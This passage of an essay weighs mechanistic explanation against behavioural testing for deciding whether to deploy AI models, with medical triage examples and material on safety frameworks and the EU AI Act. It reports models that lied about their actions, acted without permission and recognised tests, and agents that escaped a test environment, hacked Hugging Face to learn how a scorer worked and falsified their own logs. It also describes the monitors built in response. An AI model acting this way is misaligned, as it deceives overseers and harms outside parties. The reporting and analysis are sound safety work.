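In June 2026, ARC announced a public contest to improve on its algorithms, with at least $100,000 in prizes. The networks in the opening phase were 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep, well within the range where depth causes problems. The current phase uses networks 1,024 wide and 16 deep, and entries close on 17 October 2026, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. A high score will not necessarily mean a better explanation. ARC offers separate prizes for methods that improve understanding, and is less interested in those that rely heavily on sampling or on opaque code optimised by a language model, according to its *Algorithmic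 contribution prize guidelines*. Most of the strong entries may still remain unexplained. *A technique census of Phase 1* mentions one contestant who found 864 submissions that had outscored theirs, nearly all of them undocumented.

### Estimating very small probabilities

Rare failures are the main reason for ARC's interest in these methods. Sampling becomes useless for them at a definite point. If an event has a small probability p, an estimate from N samples has an expected squared error of about p/N. Someone who does no work at all and guesses zero has a squared error of p². Sampling is therefore worse than guessing zero whenever

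p/N > p², which means p < 1/N

Wu and colleagues tested cumulant propagation on this problem by using it to estimate how often an activation in a random network would exceed a high threshold. They gave it about as much computation as 5,695 sampling runs, with which sampling could not reliably estimate probabilities below about one in 5,700. The mechanistic estimates had a typical error of less than 30% for events a hundred times rarer than that, around one in 570,000. They remained better than every alternative the researchers tried until the probability fell to about one in 57 million, nearly 10,000 times below the sampling limit.

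The rule of three requires about 1.7 million tests without a failure to give an upper limit of one in 570,000. But it holds for any model, while the mechanistic figure applies to random networks.

For language models, the evidence favours importance sampling, a method that depends less on understanding the model. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compared two ways of estimating how often small transformers would produce a particular rare token. (This is Gabriel Wu; the lead author of the work on random networks is Wilson Wu.) The first was importance sampling, done here by searching for inputs that lead to the rare token. The second, activation extrapolation, fits a probability distribution to the scores that the model gives on ordinary inputs, and calculates how often the rare token's score would be the highest. Both gave better estimates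 than ordinary sampling, and importance sampling gave the best.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) identifies a weakness in one extrapolation method. It considers tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. The method splits each recorded activation into a part that favours the rare token and a remainder, then combines every part of the first kind with every remainder. A thousand recorded activations give a million combinations, some of which may produce the token even if none of the original activations did.

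This works if the two parts are independent, but the method guarantees only that they are uncorrelated. For example, a number that is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1 is uncorrelated with its square, even though it determines the square. Recombining the two at random could pair 0 with a square of 1, which is impossible. Similarly, the recombined activations can include some that the model would never produce, which biases the estimate.

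### Trained networks and real questions

Cumulant propagation would not work on the hospital's model, even if the model were not a transformer. The method drops high-order cumulants because they are small in a random network, but training can make particular ones large, and the model may rely on those to do its job. ARC compares its result to the base case of a proof by induction, which establishes a claim for the starting point. The inductive step, which ARC expects to be much harder, would update the explanation after each step of gradient descent to identify which additional cumulants the estimator should track.

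Wu and colleagues have already trained a tiny network on a mechanistic estimate instead of on samples. They adjusted a network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16. This was slightly less efficient than ordinary training, perhaps because the smaller network stopped being random as it learned. Training this way would push the weights away from a very rare and very harmful output that ordinary training may never come across, as long as the estimate includes that output.

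Another obstacle is that real inputs, such as the questions pharmacists will ask next year, have no formula like the one for a normal distribution. No analysis of a model can show how often people will ask about a newly approved drug, so someone has to collect data. *A Mike's-Eye View* proposes learning the distribution of questions from data, then deducing what the model does with them. It accepts sampling the questions because nobody has optimised them to mislead developers, whereas training has optimised the model to look good to its developers, and possibly to fool them. This seems reasonable for pharmacists, but less so for users trying to make the model misbehave, because they adapt their questions to it.

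Finally, the method needs a precise definition of the output whose frequency it estimates. "The activation exceeds 3" is precise enough, but "this answer is dangerous" has the vagueness that was already the most serious obstacle to verifying language models. ARC suggests using another program, perhaps built from language models, to label outputs as catastrophic or not. The method would then estimate how often that program labels an output catastrophic, which would leave out any catastrophic outputs the program missed.

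In August 2026, ARC's new executive director announced in *returning to arc* that the organisation would spend the next six months working on techniques for finding mechanistic explanations and using them to detect and correct misalignment. The programme has a demanding and well-defined test of understanding, but no one has yet met it for a trained network of practical size.

### Explanations that nobody can read

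Even if the programme succeeds, people may not understand the result, because ARC expects the structure of large networks to be far too complicated for anyone to grasp in full. It imagines explanations written in a formal language, which might be as long and unreadable as the list of weights. A computer program would use them to calculate the answers people want. ARC calls its approach "ambitious" and "mechanistic", but says it may not be "interpretability".

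ARC argues that this counts as understanding because it meets a stricter standard than most readable explanations do. A person who reads that a feature represents Texas may feel they understand the model and still be unable to say how often it will get a state capital wrong. An explanation that yields accurate rates across a huge number of randomly chosen contexts must capture a good deal about how the model works. Hilton suggests that the matching sampling principle could provide a formal definition of mechanistic interpretability. That would let researchers measure progress without having to decide whether a label such as "Texas" is a good description.

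De Regt and Dieks would probably disagree, because people could not follow such an explanation, just as they could not follow the oracle's predictions. ARC can reply that its estimator is not a black box, since people can inspect every step of the deduction. But people can also inspect every step of a forward pass, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi's reasons for rejecting a printout of those steps apply equally to an unreadable explanation that is as long as the weights.

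A more practical objection is that people would have to trust the explanation without checking it. ARC does not require the estimator to be able to verify the explanation it receives. ARC argues that verification is unnecessary if the procedure that builds explanations is reliable on average over many training runs. But the hospital has one model from one training run. A guarantee that holds on average allows the estimate to be badly wrong for a few models, and nobody could tell from an unreadable explanation that theirs is one of them.

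Starting again from the finished weights might not help. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient analysis of its code reveals more than its inputs and outputs do. If an algorithm were hidden in a network's weights this way, neither a person nor a program could recover it afterwards. This is one reason *A Mike's-Eye View* recommends recording structure during training, before it can be hidden. An outside buyer would then depend on the developer to have kept that record.

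People who understand a mechanism can also notice things they weren't looking for. Gurnee and colleagues found inputs that made Claude miscount because they could see how its attention heads worked. ARC could follow the geometry of its ten-weight network, and so found that the network fails on nearly equal numbers. An estimator computes only the statistic that someone specifies, such as the rate of dangerous answers, so it wouldn't reveal a failure on nearly equal numbers unless someone thought to check for one. People could easily estimate many more statistics, which would recover some of what they lose by not being able to read the explanation, but they would still have to know which ones to estimate.

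## What each kind of knowledge supports when a model is put to use

A hospital deciding whether to use a large model can measure how often the model is wrong, but it can't get a full account of how the model works, because nobody has one. Doctors have long been in the same position with drugs, though people disagree about how similar the two cases are.

### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

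In 2019, the philosopher Alex John London argued that hospitals should not reject an accurate AI system merely because nobody can explain it. He based this on cases such as aspirin and lithium. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they have used lithium to stabilise moods for half a century although its mechanism is still uncertain.

An engineer can justify a bridge's design from theory because the theory of loads and materials is nearly complete. Theories of disease have large gaps, so London considers a careful trial better evidence that a treatment works than an explanation of why it should. Plausible explanations have also harmed patients. Surgeons long treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as possible, on the theory that this made recurrence less likely, until a series of trials showed it was wrong. In another trial, of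 people at high risk of lung cancer, researchers stopped early because those who took beta-carotene and retinol got more cancer and died more often than those who did not.

London adds that doctors' own judgement is opaque. A doctor who adjusts a treatment for an elderly patient with three other illnesses often can't say exactly how she weighed them, and the reasons she gives afterwards may not be the ones that led to her decision. A computer model is at least easier to test than a doctor's judgement.

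He proposes treating a model like a drug approved only for certain conditions. Hospitals would use it only for tasks on which it has proved accurate with data from several places, and only after researchers had compared it with current practice in a trial that measures patients' outcomes. Hospitals would keep checking its accuracy afterwards. This is stricter than most tests of language models. A score on a set of questions, or even on old medical records, measures only the model's answers. In the equivalent of a drug trial, doctors would treat some patients with the model's help and others without it, and researchers would compare how the patients fare.

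Da Silva offers a narrower defense of unexplained medical AI, covering at least the lower-risk kinds, provided that they pass rigorous performance tests. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the arguments on both sides, finds a compelling case against black boxes that act on their own, but not against every medical AI that lacks an explanation. The case against an unexplained model therefore depends a good deal on whether a competent person reviews its output before it affects the patient.

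### Models that people can read

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin thinks people often accept black-box models unnecessarily. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she discusses COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. It uses more than 130 facts about a person, and its formula is a trade secret. The machine-learning method CORELS produced three rules that use only age, sex and the number of past offences, and they were about as accurate as COMPAS on data from one Florida county.

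A longer list of inputs also leaves more room for mistakes. If staff mistype 1% of entries, independently of one another, the chance of at least one error among 130 entries is

1 − 0.99¹³⁰ ≈ 0.73

For three entries, it is about 0.03.

Another of Rudin's examples is a points table for the risk of arrest within three years of release. People get a point for having at least two previous arrests and another for being between 18 and 24, lose a point for being 40 or over, and so on. The risks in the table follow a simple formula, where s is the total:

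risk = 1 / (1 + exp(1 − s))

A 23-year-old with two previous arrests and no other points scores 2, which gives a risk of 73%. Anyone can check the sum, and a judge can see that the table ignores how serious the latest crime was. COMPAS ignores this too, but Rudin suspects that many judges don't know it.

Rudin is sceptical about the common practice of adding a second, simpler model to explain a black box. If the simpler model always matched the black box, nobody would need the black box. If it matches 90% of the time, a user can't tell which explanations are for the 10% of cases where the two models differ. Even a simpler model that matches closely may use different inputs from the black box. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model that included race to COMPAS's scores and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin thinks it may depend only on factors correlated with race, such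 as age and criminal history.

Her argument is strongest for data in tables, where each entry has a clear meaning. When she and others predicted failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms they tried differed in performance by at most 1%. Being able to read the results helped them find errors in the data, and correcting those errors improved the predictions significantly. As of 2018, she had not come across a high-stakes task that required a complete black box.

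Rudin suggests banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when a readable model performs equally well. This rule might exclude a large neural network for estimating a patient's risk from age, pulse and blood pressure. It would probably allow a language model to answer pharmacists' written questions, because no readable model does this as well.

### Whether a model is like a drug

A drug that doctors prescribed thirty years ago is the same molecule today, while general models change every few weeks or months. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, writes that OpenAI had a candidate to succeed GPT-6 Astra less than a month after releasing it. A drug also acts on human bodies, which are similar enough that a trial on a few thousand people provides evidence about millions, whereas a general model has to handle anything people type.

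London's proposal partly answers this objection, because it treats every task as a separate use that needs its own evidence. A hospital could apply the same rule to every new version or, with the developer's agreement, keep using the version it tested, since the weights stay the same until someone changes them. Drugs are also less predictable than the objection implies. Patients in ordinary clinics are often older or sicker than those in trials, and doctors have to guess how much difference this makes. But testing each use separately works only for a model with a definite job, because nobody can run a trial for every use of a general chatbot.

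London and the supporters of readable models disagree most clearly about a system that estimated the risk of dying from pneumonia. A neural network was more accurate than the alternatives, but it estimated a lower risk for patients with asthma than for other patients. Fewer asthmatic patients died because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. The researchers preferred a less accurate model in which they could see and correct how it handled asthma.

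London replies that the network correctly predicted who would die under normal care, and that the mistake would be to use those predictions to decide who needed care. He is right that no explanation of the network can turn an answer to the first question into an answer to the second. But someone has to notice that the questions differ, and a readable rule such as "asthma lowers the risk" makes this much easier. The accuracy figure did not reveal the problem, because the predictions were accurate. A trial that used the network to choose who went to intensive care would probably have exposed it, but only after some patients had died.

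### A model that sorts emergency patients

Suppose a hospital tries out a model that sorts emergency patients into those who need a doctor immediately and those who can wait. Of 10,000 patients in the trial, 1,000 turn out to be urgent. The model would have wrongly classed 20 of these as able to wait, compared with 50 for the nurses. Each would also have wrongly classed 900 of the other 9,000 as urgent.

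The model misses 2% of urgent patients (±0.9 percentage points), and the nurses miss 5% (±1.4). If the hospital sees 5,000 urgent patients a year, it can expect the model to miss about 100 of them and the nurses to miss about 250. This is a good reason to use this version of the model for this task on similar patients, even without knowing its mechanism.

The figures also give the risk for someone who is told to wait. The model tells 8,120 people to wait, and 20 of them are urgent:

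20 / 8,120 ≈ 0.25%

A second hospital then adopts the model. One in five of its patients is urgent, instead of one in ten. If the model makes the same proportion of mistakes on urgent and non-urgent patients as before, it will miss 40 of 2,000 urgent patients and tell 7,240 people to wait, so the risk is

40 / 7,240 ≈ 0.55%

Being told to wait is now more than twice as risky, although the model is no worse. The second hospital can work this out beforehand if it knows how many of its patients are urgent.

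The overall miss rate can also hide differences between groups. For example, the model might have missed 9 of 900 urgent patients with typical symptoms (1%) and 11 of 100 older urgent patients who felt little pain (11%). At a hospital where half of the urgent patients belong to the second group, the miss rate would be about 6%. Again, testers can predict this without looking inside the model, but only if they recorded the right groups. A hundred patients are also too few for a precise estimate, since the margin of error on the 11% is about six points.

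The hardest changes to foresee are those that nobody thought to record. Rudin cites a network for reading X-rays that had picked up on the word "portable" in the image, which indicates the type of machine and not the patient's condition. Suppose the nurses at the first hospital attach portable heart monitors to patients who look very ill, and the sorting model has learned to treat the monitor's label as a sign of urgency. For 300 of the 1,000 urgent patients, the label decides the result. The hospital then buys new monitors that add no label. If the model now misses 30% of those 300 patients and 2% of the other 700, it misses

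90 + 14 = 104

which is 10.4%, or about twice the nurses' rate. The model and the patients are the same as before, and nothing in the trial suggested that this would happen.

Continued checks of the kind London recommends would catch the problem. With about 96 urgent patients a week, the hospital would see about ten misses instead of two. It could probably notice the increase within a week or two if missed cases were found quickly, but about eight more urgent patients would be left waiting each week.

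### What a mechanism would add

An account of the mechanism could locate the fault by showing that the monitor's label feeds into the rating. If someone already suspects the label, it is easier to delete it from old records and run the model again. Evidence from inside the model is most useful for finding a dependence that nobody suspects. Rudin claims that a readable model, or even an explanation of the network, would have revealed the problem with the X-rays. Her claim about explanations seems too confident, given her own doubts about them.

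Knowing the cause can also help people repair a model. Lee and colleagues cite a concept bottleneck model for knee X-rays whose predictions improved significantly when experts corrected the signs of arthritis it had recognised. Repairs to language models are less dependable because steering a feature gives uneven results. The hospital could instead retrain its sorting model without the labels. Either change would produce a different model, which the hospital would need to test again.

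The greatest benefit would be warning of a failure before it happened. If the hospital knew that the model relied on the monitor's label, it could check the effect of new monitors before buying them. But several explanations may fit the familiar records equally well and still imply different results when the monitors change.

Knowing the mechanism could also help the hospital justify a decision to the person it affected. Suppose a woman had to wait because of the model's rating, her condition got worse, and she asks why she had to wait. The hospital can truthfully reply that the model misses fewer urgent patients than the nurses do. That is a reason to use the model, but it does not explain her rating. If the missing label decided her rating, the hospital could have corrected the fault, and she has stronger grounds for complaint than if her symptoms had been misleading. With a points table,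 she could have seen the reasons directly.

One proposal is to have a second algorithm produce a medical justification for each decision, so that doctors can spot a bad decision by its bad justification. A post on the medical publisher BMJ's blogs objects that the best decision may have no plausible justification in current medical knowledge, as with lithium. Doctors who trusted only decisions with good justifications would reject some correct ones.

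Readable reasons may still be worth a small loss of accuracy if they affect what staff do. Suppose nurses can't see why the model rates patients as it does, so they ignore it for a fifth of urgent patients and miss 5% of those. The combined miss rate is

0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 5% = 2.6%

A readable model that missed 2.5% would be slightly better, provided nurses always followed it. If it missed 4%, the hospital should prefer the black box. The trial can measure how staff respond to each model.

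### What OpenAI bases its decisions on

AI companies make a similar decision about each new model, but for a much wider range of uses. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the decision depends on the model's capabilities. If a model reaches "High" capability in a dangerous area, OpenAI does not release it until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. If it reaches "Critical", OpenAI also requires safeguards during development. An internal group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees their decisions. Capability is an output characteristic, which testers usually measure by giving the model tasks.

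OpenAI also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October 2026, because of how the model behaved in tests. Mowshowitz quotes an interview in which OpenAI's head of safety systems told the *Wall Street Journal* that the model had got worse in two ways. It was not always honest with users about what it had or hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services when this might be unsafe.

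OpenAI did not need to know why the model had become less honest to make this decision. An observed failure is enough reason to hold a model back, whatever caused it. A clean result is weaker evidence for releasing one, since the model may have recognised the tests. The cause does matter for future models, which OpenAI hopes to build by training the same base model further. If it doesn't know what made GPT-6.1 Astra deceptive, it will have to test each successor for the same fault and may find it again.

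On 29 September, the day after reports of the cancelled release, OpenAI proposed that companies write something like a safety case before they train their most advanced models. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case, a practice from other safety-critical industries, as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. Its guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour, and not the model's later use.

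According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, the guidelines would have developers review the training data, avoid rewarding models that cheat, and keep tamper-proof records of the models' actions. Developers would also measure how often a model recognises tests and set a rate at which further progress would be blocked. Several senior managers would each have a veto over a training run, and a run would stop automatically if nobody responded in time to a serious alert.

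Most of these measures concern a model's behaviour, or limit the harm it can do if it behaves badly. Mowshowitz's summary of the guidelines also includes finding the root cause of misaligned behaviour, which comes closer to requiring knowledge of the mechanism. He thinks the whole list would be a great improvement, but would still not be a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. One of his worries is that it relies on developers being able to list the risks.

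OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says the company can't yet fully rely on a model's alignment to prevent harm. OpenAI therefore trains its most advanced models without live internet access and has other models try to break out of the same environment. As a model moves from training to use by employees and then by the public, OpenAI relies less on isolation and more on the model's alignment and on controls in the surrounding system. Each step requires a safety review.

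Evidence from inside the model has a smaller role. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes a monitoring system that begins with probes, which look for suspicious patterns in the activations. Other models then read the reasoning and tool use, and investigate further if necessary. A probe can flag a pattern without showing what caused it, so this system uses internal evidence for prediction. Anthropic went slightly further by intervening inside Claude Sonnet 4.5, suppressing its recognition of tests to check whether the behavioural results were trustworthy. Neither use comes close to explaining how the model decides what to do.

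According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's latest proposal would require companies to show adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to pass an agreed level of capability. The criteria for the first level would focus on how well people can monitor the model. In OpenAI's example, a model that writes in its chain of thought that it intends to cheat is easier to monitor than one that leaves this out. The safety argument therefore depends on the model's written reasoning, which can omit what determined its answer.

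To set the levels, OpenAI favours perplexity, together with other evaluations. Perplexity is another way of expressing the loss L:

perplexity = exp(L)

A loss of 2 gives a perplexity of about 7.4, which means the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 7.4 equally likely tokens. Loss is a convenient measure because developers can forecast it unusually well before training. But it is a poor guide to particular abilities, and OpenAI's chief scientist acknowledges that it doesn't capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning and is hard to compare between companies. Outsiders also can't verify the figures OpenAI has published.

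### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, AI agents at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had extensive records of what the agents did, but finding out why took a separate investigation. Three researchers from METR and Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices and published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' chains of thought, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another.

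OpenAI first reported that the agents were trying to steal solutions to the test, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR concluded instead that the agents already had a way to produce the answers but believed the automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained them. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had not included such a check. Many of the agents also had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended because of mistakes in the test.

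Both accounts fit the fact that the agents broke in, but the best way to prevent another incident depends on which is right. If the agents wanted the answers, the obvious remedy is to protect the answers better. If they had impossible tasks and a false belief about the scoring, removing those tasks and describing the scoring accurately might do more.

METR's account explains the agents' behaviour by what they believed and wanted, an approach Dennett calls the intentional stance. It doesn't describe the computation that produced their decisions. The account implies predictions, such as that fewer agents would have joined the attack if their tasks had been possible. The investigators could not test this on the main model involved because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and OpenAI said that its own researchers could not use it either. In the LessWrong discussion of the report, *Brief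 independent investigation of agents' behavior*, one reader objected that the investigators had to answer seven set questions, none of them about how the behaviour had arisen.

The evidence has weaknesses beyond the usual doubts about chains of thought. The agents being studied had looked for ways to falsify their own records, and about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained successful falsifications, though all the ones it found were small. Three people could not read all the material, so they relied heavily on other AI agents, which were often unreliable. One failed to say clearly that a deceptive action was malicious, and a second suggested that the first might have made the action sound more worrying than it was. METR's conclusion about the scorer is still plausible because the agents being studied discussed it in so many messages, but METR says only that this "seemed" to be the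 main motive.

Roughly 1,200 agents used the shared message board, and about 700 took part in the attack. At least one recognised the activity as malicious and stayed away. Knowing one agent's reasons is therefore not enough to predict what another would do in similar circumstances. One of the investigators later published an essay called *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, so even someone who studies such risks had not foreseen it.

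Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the investigators to examine only a few days in July. Weeks before its findings came out, METR had called for companies to keep systematic records of such incidents and to investigate the most serious ones in depth, including how training and deployment conditions gave rise to the motives. OpenAI has begun to publish reports of misaligned behaviour, but it warns that these individual cases do not show how common the behaviour is, according to The Standard's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* (2026). Even a well-explained failure may be the only one of its kind, and a failure rate would show how common such failures are without identifying their causes.

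OpenAI also tested its new monitoring system by replaying the records of the attack. Business Today reports that the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped from their test environment, more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. This is good evidence that the system would catch the same events again, but weaker evidence that it would catch an incident that looks different, since OpenAI designed it after this one.

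### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act sets rules for "high-risk" systems, including those that triage emergency patients. Four of the Act's duties require different kinds of knowledge.

| Duty | What the Act requires | Knowledge it calls for |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The maker must achieve a suitable level of accuracy, maintain it over the system's life and state it in the instructions | Error rates on the intended patients, measured repeatedly |
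| Transparency | The maker must enable users to interpret the output and must describe the system's limits | Error rates for different groups and conditions, and some idea of what could make the system fail |
| Human oversight | The people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, avoid trusting it too readily, and overrule or stop it | Some way to tell which outputs are doubtful |
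| Explanation | The organisation using the system must explain its role in a decision, and the main elements of that decision, to a person who is seriously affected | The procedure and the factors that decided the case |

Testing is enough to meet most of the duty of accuracy. It also meets much of the duty of transparency, although the maker of the sorting model could honestly list every limit it knew of and still leave out the monitor's label. Human oversight requires more than an overall miss rate, because a nurse has to decide whether to overrule the model for one particular patient.

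These duties do not apply yet. The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for systems on the list, but an amending law that came into force in July 2026 postponed it. The duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as emergency triage, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review).

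The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk". OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company assesses and reduces such risks in models it has released. In some cases it also covers models used only inside the company, because those models might get around human oversight. These rules apply to the developer, so a hospital that builds a sorting system on a general model would still need its own evidence about its own patients.

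The right to an explanation comes closest to requiring knowledge of the mechanism, but may not require it. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, restricts decisions made solely by automatic processing, and Rudin found it unclear whether an explanation under that law has to be accurate, complete or faithful to the model. The AI Act requires a clear and meaningful explanation, which leaves room for a similar dispute. The hospital could tell the woman who had to wait that the model rated her as non-urgent, that her pulse and blood pressure were normal, and that a nurse accepted the rating. All of this could be true even if the missing label on her monitor had decided the rating.
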